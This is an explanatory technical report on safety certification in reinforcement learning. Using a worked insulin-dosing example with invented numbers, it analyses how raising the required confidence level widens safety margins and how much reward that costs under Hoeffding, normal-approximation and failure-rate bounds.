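# How the required confidence level affects the reward lost to safety certification in reinforcement learning

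## What a safety certificate promises and how it costs reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its rule for choosing actions, called a policy, to collect more reward. Researchers have tried or proposed the method for robots, radio networks, advertising and drug dosing, and in several of these fields a policy that earns a lot of reward can do damage along the way. A safety certificate is a statistical statement, made from limited data before the policy is put into use, that the policy stays within a stated safety limit. Whoever wants a certificate has to decide how much confidence to require, and 95 percent is a common choice. Requiring more confidence rules out some safe policies, possibly including the best one available.

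### The constrained problem

For example, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) uses a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The policy is a calculator that sets how much insulin the person injects before a meal, and one episode is one day. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, and too much pushes it dangerously low.

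The return is the total reward that a policy collects in one episode. Here, let it be the hours of the day that blood sugar spends in the healthy range. The safety cost is the number of minutes it spends too low. (These measures, and all the numbers attached to them below, are invented for the arithmetic.) Write J(π) for the average return of a policy π, which is its performance, and C(π) for its average safety cost. The problem is then:

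maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where d is the cost limit, say 30 minutes a day. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, give the same formulation under its usual name, a constrained Markov decision process.

The clinic needs a confidence level because it doesn't know C(π); if it did, this would be ordinary optimisation. It has only a record of some days, and a policy can look safe on that record by luck. Adding a penalty for low blood sugar to the reward doesn't fix this. In the 2019 simulations, a standard algorithm with such a penalty often proposed calculators that made low blood sugar more common.

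### The safety test

Much of this literature relies on a test from *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015). *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) introduced the general framework and named algorithms that meet such guarantees "Seldonian", after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

Suppose the clinic has 500 logged days. It begins by splitting them: 100 days for choosing a policy and 400 held back for testing it. (The 2015 algorithm used the same proportions, one fifth and four fifths.)

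The algorithm uses the 100 days to pick a single candidate, the policy with the highest estimated return among those it predicts will pass the safety test. Without that prediction, UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial on the method, warns that the candidate will often fail. The algorithm makes the prediction by running the test on the 100 days as if there were 400 of them. Where return and safety conflict, the prediction is too optimistic, because the search has already fitted the candidate to those days. To correct for this, the tutorial doubles the width of the confidence interval used in the prediction, which it calls a hack.

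Next the algorithm turns to the 400 held-out days and computes an upper confidence bound on the candidate's average cost:

U = c̄ + t · s / √m

Here c̄ is the average cost measured on the held-out days, s is the standard deviation of the daily cost, m is the number of days, and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution, which grows as the permitted error probability δ shrinks. The bound is one-sided because only a cost that is too high matters. With c̄ = 25 minutes, s = 40 and m = 400, the term s/√m is 2 minutes. At 95 percent confidence t is about 1.65, so U is 28.3 minutes. This is below the limit of 30, so the clinic deploys the candidate. If U had been above 30, the algorithm would have returned "No Solution Found" and the clinic would have kept its old calculator, the fallback policy.

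The logged days come from the old calculator, so the algorithm uses importance weighting to estimate what the new one would have done. Each logged day counts for more or less depending on how likely the new calculator was to choose the same doses. The 40 minutes above is the spread of these weighted costs.

The safety test leaves out a fifth of the data because testing several policies on all of it would raise the chance of error. The 2015 paper illustrates this with two policies. If the algorithm tests both on all the data and returns whichever passes, it errs whenever either one passes wrongly, so its error probability can reach 2δ. A real search considers far more than two policies. Holding data back for one test of one candidate avoids the problem however the candidate was found, so the test is easy to add to other training methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence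 Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models, with helpfulness as the reward and harmfulness as the cost.

*SNPL* (2025) argues that splitting the data often leads to an unstable choice of policy or a test with too little statistical power. The paper proposes a method that learns from the entire data set while keeping a high-confidence guarantee.

The 2017 paper notes that an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" satisfies the definition. The safety guarantee is therefore easy to meet by itself, but hard to meet while still deploying a good policy. The convention also counts "No Solution Found" as a safe outcome, which is true only if the fallback policy is acceptable. If the old calculator causes more low blood sugar than the rejected one, refusing to replace it reduces the patient's safety as well as the reward.

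### What 1 − δ covers

In symbols, a Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data, a(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns when it receives D, and g measures how far a policy exceeds the limit, so that in the example g(π) = C(π) − d. The 2019 paper stresses that D is the only source of randomness in this expression. The probability runs over data sets that the clinic might have collected. It does not run over patients, or over days of treatment.

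If a thousand clinics, each with its own 500 days, all run the same procedure at 95 percent confidence, the guarantee is only that on average at most 50 of them will deploy a calculator whose true average cost is above 30 minutes.

The full 5 percent chance of a mistaken certificate applies only to a policy exactly at the limit. On the figures above, a calculator that truly averages 31 minutes passes the test in about 1.6 percent of data sets, and one that averages 36 minutes passes in about two in a million. Most of the mistaken certificates that δ permits therefore go to policies only slightly over the limit. δ does not measure how bad a mistaken certificate would be, or the chance that this calculator harms someone, since a calculator well inside the limit still produces bad days.

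Haroon and Fleming, who study certificates for training data rather than policies, point out that this type of guarantee bounds the joint probability of issuing a certificate and being wrong. Reading δ as the share of certified policies that are unsafe is therefore a subtler mistake. That share can be much higher. Suppose 900 of the thousand clinics end up with a candidate just above the limit, and 100 with a safe one. About 45 of the unsafe candidates pass. If 60 of the safe ones pass, then 45 of the 105 certified calculators are unsafe, or about 43 percent. The guarantee still holds, because 45 in a thousand is under 5 percent. The unsafe share depends on how good the candidates were to begin with, which δ does not measure.

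Statisticians have long disagreed about whether one can attach a probability to an individual certificate. Thomas and colleagues argued in 2017 that a given policy is either safe or it isn't, so the probability that it is safe can only be 0 or 1. *SafeRestore* (2026), which certifies image-restoration software, calls its guarantee "a repeated-sampling statement, not a posterior probability". Lee (2026), in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn’t (Or Does It?)*, argues that this either-or reading is not the only legitimate one. Lee may well be right, but the clinic would still need some idea of how often its candidates are safe to get from the certificate to a probability for this particular calculator, as the 900 and 100 above illustrate. The safety test doesn't provide that information. People often skip this step. Across the 55 studies reviewed in *Inferences of p-values, statistically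 significant results, and confidence intervals*, even readers with advanced statistical training mistook confidence intervals for probabilities about the true value.

Whatever the value of δ, the guarantee also depends on several assumptions. The future has to resemble the logged past, and Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh warn that their probabilities become approximate when it doesn't. The cost has to measure the harm that people care about. The t-test used above treats the average of the 400 costs as normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples but not exact. The 2017 paper calls algorithms that rely on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian".

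### Two different percentages

So far the limit has applied to an average cost. Many safety requirements instead limit the failure rate, which is how often an episode goes badly wrong. If each day has a cost of 1 when blood sugar falls to a severe low and 0 otherwise, the average cost is the failure rate. The cost limit then becomes a failure tolerance, p\*, the largest true failure rate per episode that a certified policy may have.

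A certificate of this kind carries two percentages, and people confuse them constantly. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, word theirs so that both are visible: with confidence at least 1 − δ, the probability of a violation is at most ε, which is their symbol for p\*. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, who test policies that vendors supply as sealed software, assign the two numbers different jobs. Confidence deals with the uncertainty of estimating from a finite sample, and the tolerance expresses how much risk the operator will accept in use. They call a policy deployable only if the upper bound on its failure rate, computed at confidence 1 − δ, is at most p\*. (Their definition of failure includes not doing the task, because otherwise a policy could avoid every violation by ending each episode at once.)

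Consider two certificates for the insulin calculator:

- With 99.9 percent confidence, at most 5 percent of days include a severe low. A calculator that causes 18 severe lows a year can meet this.
- With 95 percent confidence, at most 0.1 percent of days include a severe low. That allows about one in every two and three quarter years, but the procedure behind the certificate may pass an unsafe calculator in up to one data set in twenty.

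Someone who asks for "99.9 percent safety" probably wants a failure tolerance p\* of 0.1 percent but may well get a confidence level of 99.9 percent instead. Research papers can be loose about this too. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) gives "the probability of causing harm should be at most 5%" as an example of a constraint that a user of a Seldonian algorithm can specify. That reads like a failure tolerance, which is incomplete without a stated δ. The difference matters for reward because moving p\* from 5 percent to 0.1 percent takes far more data than moving δ by the same amount, since rare failures seldom show up in a sample.

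### The certifiable set and the certification loss

The certifiable set is the set of policies that would pass the safety test with given data at a given confidence level. Raising the confidence level can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged. With 400 days of data, the multiplier t is about 1.65 at 95 percent and 3.11 at 99.9 percent, so every policy's bound U is higher at 99.9 percent. Any policy with a bound under 30 at 99.9 percent therefore also passes at 95 percent, but a policy that passes at 95 percent can fail at 99.9 percent. The candidate with a measured cost of 25 minutes, for example, passes at 95 percent with U = 28.3 and fails at 99.9 percent with U = 31.2. Because the 99.9 percent set contains no policies that are missing from the 95 percent set, its best return is equal or lower.

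This holds only if the data and the type of bound stay the same. Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume normality, adds b·√(ln(1/δ)/2m) to the measured average, where b is the range of possible costs. If a day's weighted cost can lie anywhere between 0 and 240 minutes, it adds 14.7 minutes at 95 percent confidence, while the t-test adds only 6.2 minutes at 99.9 percent. A 99.9 percent certificate from one method can be easier to obtain than a 95 percent certificate from another, so comparing confidence levels across papers can be misleading if the papers use different bounds.

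The certification loss is the return of the best truly safe policy minus the return of the policy that the clinic certifies and deploys. Outside a simulation, nobody knows the return of the best safe policy, so the loss usually has to be estimated against a stand-in. The loss can be negative if an unsafe policy with a higher return passes certification by chance.

The loss takes two forms. In the gradual form the clinic deploys a more cautious calculator than it needed to. In the sudden form nothing passes, and it is left with the fallback policy. Suppose the fallback gives 14 hours a day in the healthy range, and there are three possible candidates, all of them truly safe:

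| Candidate | Hours in healthy range | True minutes too low | Passes at 95% | Passes at 99.9% | Expected loss at 95% | Expected loss at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 17 | 28 | 26% | 2% | 2.2 h | 2.9 h |
| Middle | 16 | 25 | 80% | 27% | 1.4 h | 2.5 h |
| Cautious | 15 | 20 | almost always | 97% | 2.0 h | 2.0 h |

Each expected loss averages the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. At the 95 percent level, the middle candidate loses one hour relative to the bold candidate when it passes, which happens 80 percent of the time, and three hours when it fails and the clinic falls back. Its expected loss is therefore 1.4 hours.

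An algorithm that anticipates the test well would choose the middle candidate at 95 percent confidence and the cautious one at 99.9 percent. Its expected loss would rise by 0.6 hours a day, from 1.4 to 2.0. An algorithm that kept proposing the middle candidate at 99.9 percent would lose 2.5 hours, mostly through refusals. Without the cautious candidate, even the best choice at 99.9 percent would lose 2.5 hours, because no remaining candidate passes reliably.

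An average return may not show which form of loss has occurred. The *Science* paper's classification experiments separate these forms by plotting accuracy, the probability of returning any solution, and the rate of violations as separate curves against the amount of data. With little data, the sudden form can prevent any improvement. In one 2015 experiment, 50 episodes tested with the most conservative bound at 95 percent confidence never led to a change of policy.

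## Theory for average-cost limits: higher confidence adds a modest margin

When the clinic raised its confidence level from 95 to 99.9 percent, the candidate's measured cost stayed at 25 minutes and only the safety margin grew. This margin is how far below the limit the measured cost must be for the policy to pass. The reward the clinic gives up depends on how fast the margin grows as δ shrinks and how much return is lost per unit of margin. Theorists have worked out both fairly completely for limits on an average cost, and the extra loss is modest unless data are scarce.

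### How the margin grows

Suppose an operator runs a new policy for n independent test episodes, each with a cost between 0 and b. (Episodes logged under an older policy need importance weights, which can make b enormous.) Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how often the measured average c̄ falls short of the true average C by w or more:

Pr( C − c̄ ≥ w ) ≤ exp( −2nw² / b² )

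The proof uses the fact that, for any positive s, C − c̄ is at least w exactly when exp(s·n·(C − c̄)) is at least exp(s·n·w). The probability that a positive random quantity reaches a given level is at most its expected value divided by that level. Since the episodes are independent, the expected value of the exponential is a product of n expected values, one per episode, each at most exp(s²b²/8) for a cost with range b. The probability that C − c̄ is at least w is therefore at most exp(n·s²b²/8 − s·n·w). This expression is smallest at s = 4w/b², where it equals the right-hand side above.

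Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for w gives the margin:

w = b · √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

The margin depends on δ only through a logarithm under a square root. The table shows the effect for costs between 0 and 1, a limit of 0.10 and 1,000 test episodes.

| Confidence level | Margin | Highest measured cost that passes | Episodes that would keep the margin at 0.039 |
|---|---|---|---|
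| 95% | 0.039 | 0.061 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 0.048 | 0.052 | 1,540 |
| 99.9% | 0.059 | 0.041 | 2,310 |
| 99.99% | 0.068 | 0.032 | 3,070 |

Raising confidence from 95 to 99.9 percent cuts the permitted error probability δ fifty-fold but widens the margin only 1.52 times. Keeping the old margin requires 2.3 times the data, and each further tenfold cut in δ requires about 770 more episodes here. Halving the margin at a fixed confidence level takes four times the data.

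The range b matters as much as the confidence level because it multiplies the margin directly. An engineer who can show that no episode's cost exceeds 0.66 offsets nearly all of the margin added by raising confidence from 95 to 99.9 percent.

### The normal approximation

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every distribution of costs within the range, so its margin must allow for the worst case, in which half the episodes have zero cost and half have the maximum. Real costs usually vary less. The t-test in the insulin example uses the measured spread instead. With many episodes, its margin is close to z·s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the cost and z is the 1 − δ quantile of the normal distribution, which is 1.645 at 95 percent confidence, 2.326 at 99 and 3.090 at 99.9. If s is 0.2, the margins for 1,000 episodes are 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, all well below Hoeffding's.

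In proportion, though, the normal margin grows faster. Between 95 and 99.9 percent confidence it widens 1.88 times, while Hoeffding's widens 1.52 times. Keeping the margin fixed takes 3.5 times as much data with the normal bound and 2.3 times as much with Hoeffding's. Hoeffding's margin grows less because it is already conservative at 95 percent, so it includes some of the extra width that higher confidence requires. It has the same form as the normal margin, with b/2 in place of s and √(2 ln(1/δ)) in place of z. That multiplier is 49 percent larger than the normal quantile at 95 percent confidence but only 20 percent larger at 99.9 percent.

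The ratios can be misleading without the episode counts. With s = 0.2, a margin of 0.039 requires about 72 episodes at 95 percent confidence and 255 at 99.9 percent under the normal approximation. Hoeffding's bound requires 1,000 and 2,310 episodes for the same margin and confidence levels.

The approximation can fail badly when costs are rare and large, which is common in safety problems. Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 1 in 2 percent of episodes and 0 in the rest, and the limit is 0.01, so the policy is unsafe. About 23 percent of samples of 72 episodes contain no costly episode. In those samples the measured average and spread are both zero, so the upper bound is zero and the policy passes. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.9 percent cuts the nominal error probability fifty-fold, but the real one stays at about 23 percent because the larger z multiplies a spread of zero.

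### From margin to reward

Let J\*(d) be the highest average return of any policy whose true average cost is at most d. Demanding a margin of w is roughly the same as optimising under the tighter limit d − w, so the certification loss is roughly J\*(d) − J\*(d − w). Where J\* is close to a straight line, this is

loss ≈ λ · w

where λ is the shadow price, the return lost per unit by which the limit is tightened. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and λ is 2. With Hoeffding's margins from the table, the loss is 0.077 at 95 percent and 0.118 at 99.9 percent. With the normal margins it is 0.021 and 0.039. Either way most operators would notice the increase, but it is smaller than the loss from having a margin at all under Hoeffding's bound, and about as large under the normal one.

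These figures treat the measured cost as equal to the true cost. But a policy whose true cost is exactly w below the limit fails the test about half the time, so an algorithm must aim lower to pass reliably. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) accounts for this with an algorithm that draws samples from a simulator, builds an estimated model of the environment, tightens the limit by w and looks for the best policy in the estimated model. If the relevant estimated costs are all within about w of the true costs, the policy it returns is safe, and the tightening reduces return by at most 2wλ. The bound includes a factor of two because the estimated cost of the best safe policy may exceed its true cost by up to w, and the tightening adds another w. In the example, this doubles the losses to 0.155 and 0.235, and their ratio stays at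 1.52.

### Where the straight line fails

The simplest exception is a limit that doesn't bind. If the policy with the highest return has a measured cost of 0.02, it passes at every confidence level in the table, and the shadow price is zero.

More often J\* is curved. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that the best return is a concave function of the limit, so each further tightening of the same size reduces the best return by at least as much as the one before. Concavity holds because an operator can mix two policies, for example by flipping a weighted coin before each episode to decide which one to run. The mixture's return and cost are then weighted averages of the two policies' returns and costs, so J\* never falls below the straight line between any two points on it.

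The shadow price at the original limit therefore underestimates the loss, and the price at the tightened limit overestimates it. A lemma in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) uses the price at the tightened limit, so it gives an upper bound. For example, the curve J\*(d) = 0.4·√(10d) has a slope of exactly 2 at the limit of 0.10. Its losses are 0.087 at 95 percent confidence and 0.143 at 99.9 percent, compared with 0.077 and 0.118 under the linear rule. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.9 percent thus increases the loss by about 65 percent instead of 52.

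If mixing is not allowed, J\* is a staircase. A clinic may have good reasons not to choose a patient's insulin calculator by coin flip. Suppose an operator has three policies, and for simplicity let the measured costs equal the true ones:

- the fallback, with a cost of 0.01 and a return of 0.50
- a middle policy, with a cost of 0.05 and a return of 0.58
- a bold policy, with a cost of 0.10 and a return of 0.68

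The bold policy is safe but fails the test at all of these confidence levels. The middle policy passes at 95 percent and 99 percent, so the loss is 0.10 at both levels. At 99.9 percent the middle policy also fails, so the fallback stays in use and the loss rises to 0.18. If mixing is allowed, the operator could combine neighbouring policies to stay just under each threshold, and the losses would return to 0.077 and 0.118. This takes very little mixing. In Wei and Li and Yang's setting, which has a single constraint, an optimal policy needs to mix at most two deterministic policies.

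### How large the shadow price can get

Nobody knows λ in advance, since it depends on the same unknown environment as the costs. Constrained-MDP theory bounds it through the slack, the distance between the limit and the average cost of some clearly safe policy. (The literature calls this the Slater constant.) If a safe policy has return J₀ and slack ξ, a lemma of Ding and colleagues gives

λ ≤ ( J\*(d) − J₀ ) / ξ

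Mixing explains why. Run the safe policy in a fraction w/ξ of episodes and the best policy in the rest. The average cost falls to at most d − w, and the return falls by the fraction w/ξ of the difference between the two policies. So the loss from a margin of w is at most

( w / ξ ) · ( J\*(d) − J₀ )

The share of the possible gain over the fallback policy that is lost to certification is at most the margin divided by the fallback's slack, which is its room below the limit. In the three-policy example the slack is 0.09, so the margin of 0.039 at 95 percent confidence loses up to 43 percent of the possible gain, and the margin of 0.059 at 99.9 percent loses up to 65 percent. If the slack were only 0.06, the same margins could lose 65 and 98 percent. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.9 percent therefore loses little extra reward when the slack is large, but can remove nearly all of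 the possible gain when it is small.

Theorems usually replace the unknown improvement J\*(d) − J₀ with the largest possible return. Many of these papers discount future rewards by a factor of γ per step, so with rewards between 0 and 1 the largest return is 1/(1 − γ). Vaswani and colleagues bound the shadow price by about 2/((1 − γ) × slack), which can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 the largest return is 100, and a slack of 10 gives a bound of 20. If the real improvement over the safe policy is 18, the formula of Ding and colleagues gives 1.8 for the same problem.

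Tightening a limit for any reason leads to the same kind of bound. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that see only part of their surroundings. Its algorithm remembers a short window of recent observations, which distorts the cost by some error e, so one safe choice is to tighten the limit by e. The best return then falls by at most e + 2e/((1 − γ)ξ′), where ξ′ is the remaining slack. The bound has the same factor of two, although the margin comes from limited memory rather than from δ. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) bounds the lost reward in terms of the slack for agents that maximise undiscounted long-run average reward. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025)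 tightens several limits at once to rule out violations of any of them.

### No algorithm can avoid the logarithm

Hoeffding's inequality is one proof technique, and a cleverer method might make extra confidence cheaper still. Vaswani and colleagues show that in the worst case it can't, beyond constant and logarithmic factors. They count the simulator samples that an algorithm needs to return, with probability about 1 − δ, a policy that never exceeds the limit on average and earns within ε of the best safe return. Up to such factors, their algorithm needs

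S·A·log(1/δ) / ( (1 − γ)⁵ ε² ξ² )

samples, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and ξ is the slack.

The formula comes from inverting the conversion from margin to reward. To lose no more than ε, the algorithm can tighten the limit only by an amount proportional to ε·(1 − γ)·ξ, because the shadow price can be as high as 2/((1 − γ)ξ). It must therefore estimate costs to that precision. With N samples per state-action pair, the squared estimation error is proportional to log(1/δ)/((1 − γ)³N), and solving for N gives the powers in the formula.

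The lower bound depends on each quantity in the same way as the upper bound, except that it has ln(1/4δ) in place of log(1/δ). To prove it, Vaswani and colleagues construct a family of problems that differ in a single transition probability. An algorithm that can't tell these problems apart will either violate the limit in one or earn too little reward in another. Telling them apart with error probability δ takes a number of samples proportional to ln(1/4δ).

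With the amount of data fixed, the achievable loss ε therefore grows like √(log(1/δ)) divided by the slack. The constants are unspecified and the result holds only for δ below some unstated value, so it doesn't give an exact ratio between the losses at 95 and 99.9 percent confidence. It does show that the slack matters more than the confidence level. Halving the slack doubles the loss, while going from 95 to 99.9 percent multiplies it by about 1.5 under Hoeffding's formula.

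An operator who is short of data can also tolerate a small violation. If the returned policy may exceed the limit by up to ε, the required number of samples drops to S·A·log(1/δ)/((1 − γ)³ε²), which no longer depends on the slack. With γ = 0.99 and a slack of 10, this reduces the number of samples by a factor of 100, ignoring constants, while relaxing the confidence level from 99.9 to 95 percent reduces it by a factor of about 2.3.

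Wei and colleagues also find, for long-run average reward, that the amount of data needed scales with 1/ξ² under strict limits but not under relaxed ones. Their lower bounds are for algorithms that succeed with probability at least 3/4, so they don't show how the data requirement changes with δ.

### The cliff at small samples

A policy can't be certified when the margin is wider than the limit, because measured cost can't be negative. With costs between 0 and 1 and a limit of 0.10, Hoeffding's margin drops to the limit once the number of episodes n reaches 50·ln(1/δ), which is 150 episodes at 95 percent confidence and 346 at 99.9 percent. With 150 to 345 episodes, a policy with no observed cost passes at 95 percent and fails at 99.9 percent.

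The same calculation works for policies with nonzero measured cost. The required number of episodes grows with the inverse square of the gap between the measured cost and the limit.

| Gap between measured cost and limit | Episodes needed at 95% | At 99% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 150 | 231 | 346 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 922 | 1,382 |
| 0.01 | 14,979 | 23,026 | 34,539 |

In every row the 99.9 percent column is 2.3 times the 95 percent column. Inside that band the higher confidence level costs the entire improvement over the fallback, so the linear rule is useless there. Outside it, the rule works about as well as before. (For costs that are only ever 0 or 1, the Clopper-Pearson bound certifies a clean record with far fewer episodes.)

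The reward lost at the cliff depends on the returns of policies with near-zero cost. In the three-policy example with mixing and 200 test episodes, the margin at 95 percent confidence is 0.087, so the operator can certify only mixtures with a measured cost below about 0.013. The best of these returns 0.507, barely more than the fallback's 0.50, so failing to certify anything at 99.9 percent loses almost no extra reward. If the operator also has a policy with no measured cost and a return of 0.60, it passes at 95 percent and the loss against the best safe policy is 0.08. At 99.9 percent it fails and the loss is 0.18. The cliff therefore loses a lot of reward when the fallback is poor and a cautious replacement would already be much better. The sensible remedy is then usually to collect more episodes, and in the first row of the table 196 more are enough to cross the whole band.

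### Many tests at once

So far the operator has tested one policy once. Many algorithms need a large number of estimates to be right at the same time, and they use a union bound. If each of M estimates has an error probability of δ/M, then the probability that any of them errs is at most δ. Hoeffding's margin becomes

w = b · √( ln(M/δ) / 2n )

Since ln(M/δ) = ln M + ln(1/δ), the number of tests adds a constant to the logarithm, and the larger this constant is, the less a change in δ matters. For 1,000 episodes and costs between 0 and 1:

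| Number of tests M | Margin at 95% | Margin at 99.9% | Growth in margin | Data needed to keep the margin fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.059 | 1.52 times | 2.31 times |
| 1,000 | 0.070 | 0.083 | 1.18 times | 1.40 times |
| 1,000,000 | 0.092 | 0.102 | 1.11 times | 1.23 times |

With λ = 2, going from 95 to 99.9 percent confidence adds 0.040 to the reward loss for a single test and 0.025 for a thousand. The increase for a thousand tests is small only relative to their margin, which at 95 percent is already wider than the margin for one test at 99.9 percent. Even a small relative increase in the margin can make certification impossible. With a million tests and a limit of 0.10, a policy with a measured cost of 0.005 passes at 95 percent, but no policy can pass at 99.9 percent.

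*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) uses a margin whose logarithm contains the product of the numbers of episodes, states, actions and cost limits. This product reaches a million even in a small problem with 25 states, 4 actions and one limit, after 10,000 episodes.

Adding cost limits widens the margin only slightly, for the same reason. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, certify a policy on several objectives at once and find that the error bound grows "almost imperceptibly", with the square root of the logarithm of the number of objectives. Other quantities can take the place of M. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, let an agent explore terrain whose dangers it has to learn, including a simulated Mars surface built from real observations. Their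 confidence interval contains log(1/δ) added to a measure of how much there is to learn about the terrain. If that measure is 20, for example, raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.9 percent widens the interval by less than 4 percent.

The held-out safety test avoids the union bound but leaves fewer test episodes. If an operator with 1,000 episodes sets aside 200 for choosing the candidate, the margin at 95 percent confidence rises from 0.039 to 0.043. Testing three or more candidates on all 1,000 episodes gives a wider margin than that. At 99.9 percent it takes six or more, because dividing δ by M then increases the logarithm by a smaller proportion. Splitting the data therefore gives a narrower margin for any realistic search. It also keeps M at 1, so the certificate stays fully sensitive to δ.

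### When the number of states swamps δ

A well-known formula shows how far this dilution can go. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, ask when logged data justify departing from an existing policy, which they call the baseline. Here the guarantee concerns the return instead of a separate cost: with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy earns at least as much as the baseline, minus a tolerance τ. The guarantee holds if the data contain every pairing of a state and an action at least N times, where

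N = ( 8V² / (τ²(1 − γ)²) ) · ln( 2·S·A·2^S / δ )

and V is the largest possible return. The term 2^S comes from a union bound. To control the total error in the estimated probabilities of the next state, the proof has to control the error for every subset of states, and S states have 2^S subsets.

The paper's test environment is a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves. For this grid, the logarithm is 5.3 + 17.3 + ln(1/δ), where the 17.3 comes from the subsets. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.9 percent increases the last term from 3.0 to 6.9 and the total from 25.6 to 29.5, so the data requirement rises by 15 percent. With 100 states, the increase would be 5 percent.

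However, the formula requires an impractical amount of data. With γ = 0.95 and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest return, every state-action pair must be observed 8.2 million times for 95 percent confidence and 9.5 million times for 99.9 percent. The paper's algorithm, SPIBB, therefore changes the baseline's behaviour only in pairs that occur more often than some threshold and copies the baseline everywhere else. In principle, a higher confidence level raises the threshold and keeps more of the policy identical to the baseline. In the experiments, however, Laroche and colleagues tune the threshold to be large enough for safety and small enough to allow improvement. They don't derive it from δ, so the experiments can't show how much reward would be lost at a higher confidence level.

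*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes most of the waste by treating a transition with many possible outcomes as a chain of steps with two outcomes each. This replaces the logarithm with ln(8S²A²/δ), which for the 25-square grid is 14.3 at 95 percent confidence and 18.2 at 99.9 percent, an increase of 27 percent. The tighter bound is more sensitive to δ because the rest of the logarithm is smaller. Low sensitivity to the confidence level can therefore be a sign of a loose bound. If a formula gives almost the same margin at 99.9 percent as at 95, it is worth checking how large the margin already is at 95.

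Even the improved thresholds of Wienhöft and colleagues are too large to use, at more than 10 million observations per state-action pair for 100 states and only 90 percent confidence. So they too start from a tuned threshold, compute the guarantee SPIBB's formula gives for it, and find the smaller thresholds that give the same guarantee under their own bounds. On the grid, the better of their two methods begins to improve on the baseline with about half the data SPIBB needs. This saving comes from tighter bounds, with no loss of confidence, and is close to the factor of 2.3 in data saved by lowering the confidence level of a single Hoeffding test from 99.9 to 95 percent.

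*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) goes further and derives bounds that don't grow with the numbers of states and actions. Its algorithm recommends a change only for actions that appear often enough in the data and look at least as good as current practice. In every other state it defers to the existing policy. Deferring state by state also makes the loss from a stricter threshold more gradual. A doctor whose data can't support a whole new treatment policy still gets recommendations for common situations, and a stricter threshold removes some of these but not necessarily all.

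## Theory for failure-rate limits: why rare failures are expensive to rule out

Testing a limit on an average cost takes fairly little data, because every episode adds some information about the average. Testing a limit on the rate of rare failures takes more. If a policy fails in one episode out of a thousand, the other 999 look just like episodes of a policy that never fails. The amount of data needed still depends on the confidence level through a logarithm, but it also grows in proportion to the rarity of the failures.

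### The zero-failure rule

The simplest test runs the policy for n independent episodes and certifies it only if none of them fails. A policy with a true failure rate of p passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The test must stop policies whose rate is above the failure tolerance p\*, and among these the one most likely to slip through is only just above it. The probability of certifying an unsafe policy is therefore at most (1 − p\*)ⁿ. Requiring this to be no more than δ and taking logarithms gives

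n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p\*)

For small p\*, ln(1 − p\*) is close to −p\*, so

n ≈ ln(1/δ) / p\*

At 95 percent confidence, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so n episodes without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is at most 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure tolerance p\* | Episodes needed at 95% | At 99% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
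| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.9 percent cuts δ fifty-fold and takes 2.3 times the data. Lowering the tolerance from 5 to 0.1 percent is also a fifty-fold cut, and it takes 51 times the data. The two insulin certificates from the start of the report therefore differ enormously in price. The clinic can show with 99.9 percent confidence that at most 5 percent of days include a severe low after 135 clean days, or about four and a half months. To show with 95 percent confidence that at most 0.1 percent do, it needs 2,995 clean days, which is more than eight years. (Both figures assume independent days, and one patient's days are not independent, so a real clinic would spread the test over many patients.)

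In a test of ln(1/δ)/p\* episodes, a policy whose failure rate is exactly at the tolerance p\* fails ln(1/δ) times on average, which is 3.0 times at 95 percent confidence and 6.9 times at 99.9 percent. A test without failures is convincing only if a barely unsafe policy would probably have failed several times. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 percent increases the expected number of failures from about three to seven, while lowering the tolerance keeps that number the same but increases the episodes needed for each expected failure.

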